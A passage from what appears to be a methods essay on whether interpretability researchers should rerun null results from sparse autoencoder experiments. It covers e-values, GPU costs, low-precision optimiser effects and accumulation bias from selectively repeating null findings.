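Neither run's e-value reaches 20, but their product does, so the researchers can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level even though they decided on the second run after seeing the first. They would also have had to count the second run if it had gone badly. If it had ended with three wins and three losses, its e-value would have been 0.26, and the product would have fallen to 1.8.

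The same approach can support a bounded claim of absence. To test the hypothesis that the latent wins at least 80% of the time, the researchers reverse the bet, multiplying the e-value by 0.5/0.8 for each win and 0.5/0.2 for each loss. Seven wins in 14 networks give an e-value of 23, enough to reject a win rate of 80% or more. As with an equivalence test, this does not rule out a smaller advantage.

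This flexibility requires more data. In one standard problem with *n* observations, an ordinary test rejects when the average is more than 1.96/√*n* from zero. The best e-value test that Grünwald and colleagues describe for this problem needs about 2.72/√*n*, so an average of a given size needs almost twice as much data to count as significant. Their preliminary experiments suggest that early stopping can avoid much of this extra data collection. Bon (2024), in *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"*, written for a meeting of the Royal Statistical Society, counts the need for more extreme data as a point in favour of e-values. That seems right for reruns of disappointing experiments, where false positives are a particular danger.

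An e-value limits the chance of a false positive only under its own null hypothesis. If the random control is a poor baseline, the latent may beat it more than half the time without any learned structure, and a rerun will make the wrong conclusion look stronger.

### What a rerun costs now

Training an SAE now takes little enough compute that limited compute is a weak reason to leave many small-scale null results unresolved. chanind-goodfire trained an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU, which also ran Gemma 2 2B. Each step processed 4,096 tokens and took 0.78 seconds. At that speed, 500 million tokens take about 27 hours.

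The run that established this lasted only 200 steps, so it shows that such an SAE can be trained but not whether it would be good. The largest dictionary whose quality anyone measured had 524,288 latents. With 262,144 latents, each step took 0.127 seconds, so training on 500 million tokens would take a little over four hours.

A rerun also needs a positive control. Training a second million-latent SAE on activations with planted directions doubles the total to about 53 GPU-hours. Under the value rule, the rerun is then justified only if finding the structure would be worth at least about 220 GPU-hours after the weak first run, or 1,300 after the strong one. These figures exclude the researcher's time, which may well cost more than the GPU time.

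Part of the saving comes from storing some of the optimiser's running averages in 8 bits instead of 32. In a comparison using 32,768 latents, this hardly changed classification scores but made reconstruction 23 times worse on the very large activations at the start of each sequence. With a different rounding method, reconstruction of those activations was about twice as bad instead, and each step took only about 1.6% longer.

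The failure depended on large activations, not unfamiliar ones, so it wouldn't necessarily affect a rare concept. But a low-precision rerun can introduce a fault that the original experiment lacked, so its positive control should use the same precision settings.

Reruns take much more compute and storage on the largest models. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* says that tens of millions of tokens are enough to train a useful SAE on a smaller model. For a first analysis of Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large open model, the company needed activations for 3 billion tokens from a single layer, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second would have taken nearly a year. Researchers who have kept their activations can reuse them if the rerun needs only a larger dictionary.

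### The case for leaving a null closed

A rerun can pass the value rule and still be a poor use of compute. If a rerun would return on average 1.5 times the value of the compute it uses, and a new experiment would return three times, a group with enough compute for only one should run the new experiment. This comparison can leave out the work a rerun saves because its code, labels and baseline already exist.

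Rerunning only disappointing results also biases the record. Suppose researchers look for 200 structures, of which 60 exist, using tests with a power of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 5%. The first round produces 30 true detections and 7 false ones, so 19% are false. If they repeat only the 163 null results, they can expect another 15 true detections and about 7 false ones, so 31% of the new detections would be false. Repeating the 37 original detections as well would expose nearly all of the false ones but fail to confirm half of the true ones.

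Medical statisticians call the general problem accumulation bias. *Accumulation Bias in Meta-Analysis* (2019) argues that it arises whenever people use earlier results to decide whether new research is necessary. *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (2026) adds that it can bias the pooled estimate in either direction. When researchers repeat only the nulls, the average across all the structures tends to be too high, because new data dilute the results that were low by chance, but nobody retests those that were high by chance. E-values still control the false-positive rate, but they don't remove the bias from a simple average of the effects.

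This is a good argument against reopening null results selectively, but a weaker one against reopening them at all. A laboratory could set aside part of its compute for repeats and choose which results to repeat, positive or null, by how much it matters to get them right. It could also leave a null result closed without claiming that the structure is absent. If the first run had a power of 0.2, "inconclusive at this budget" is an accurate verdict, and the laboratory can publish it without a rerun.
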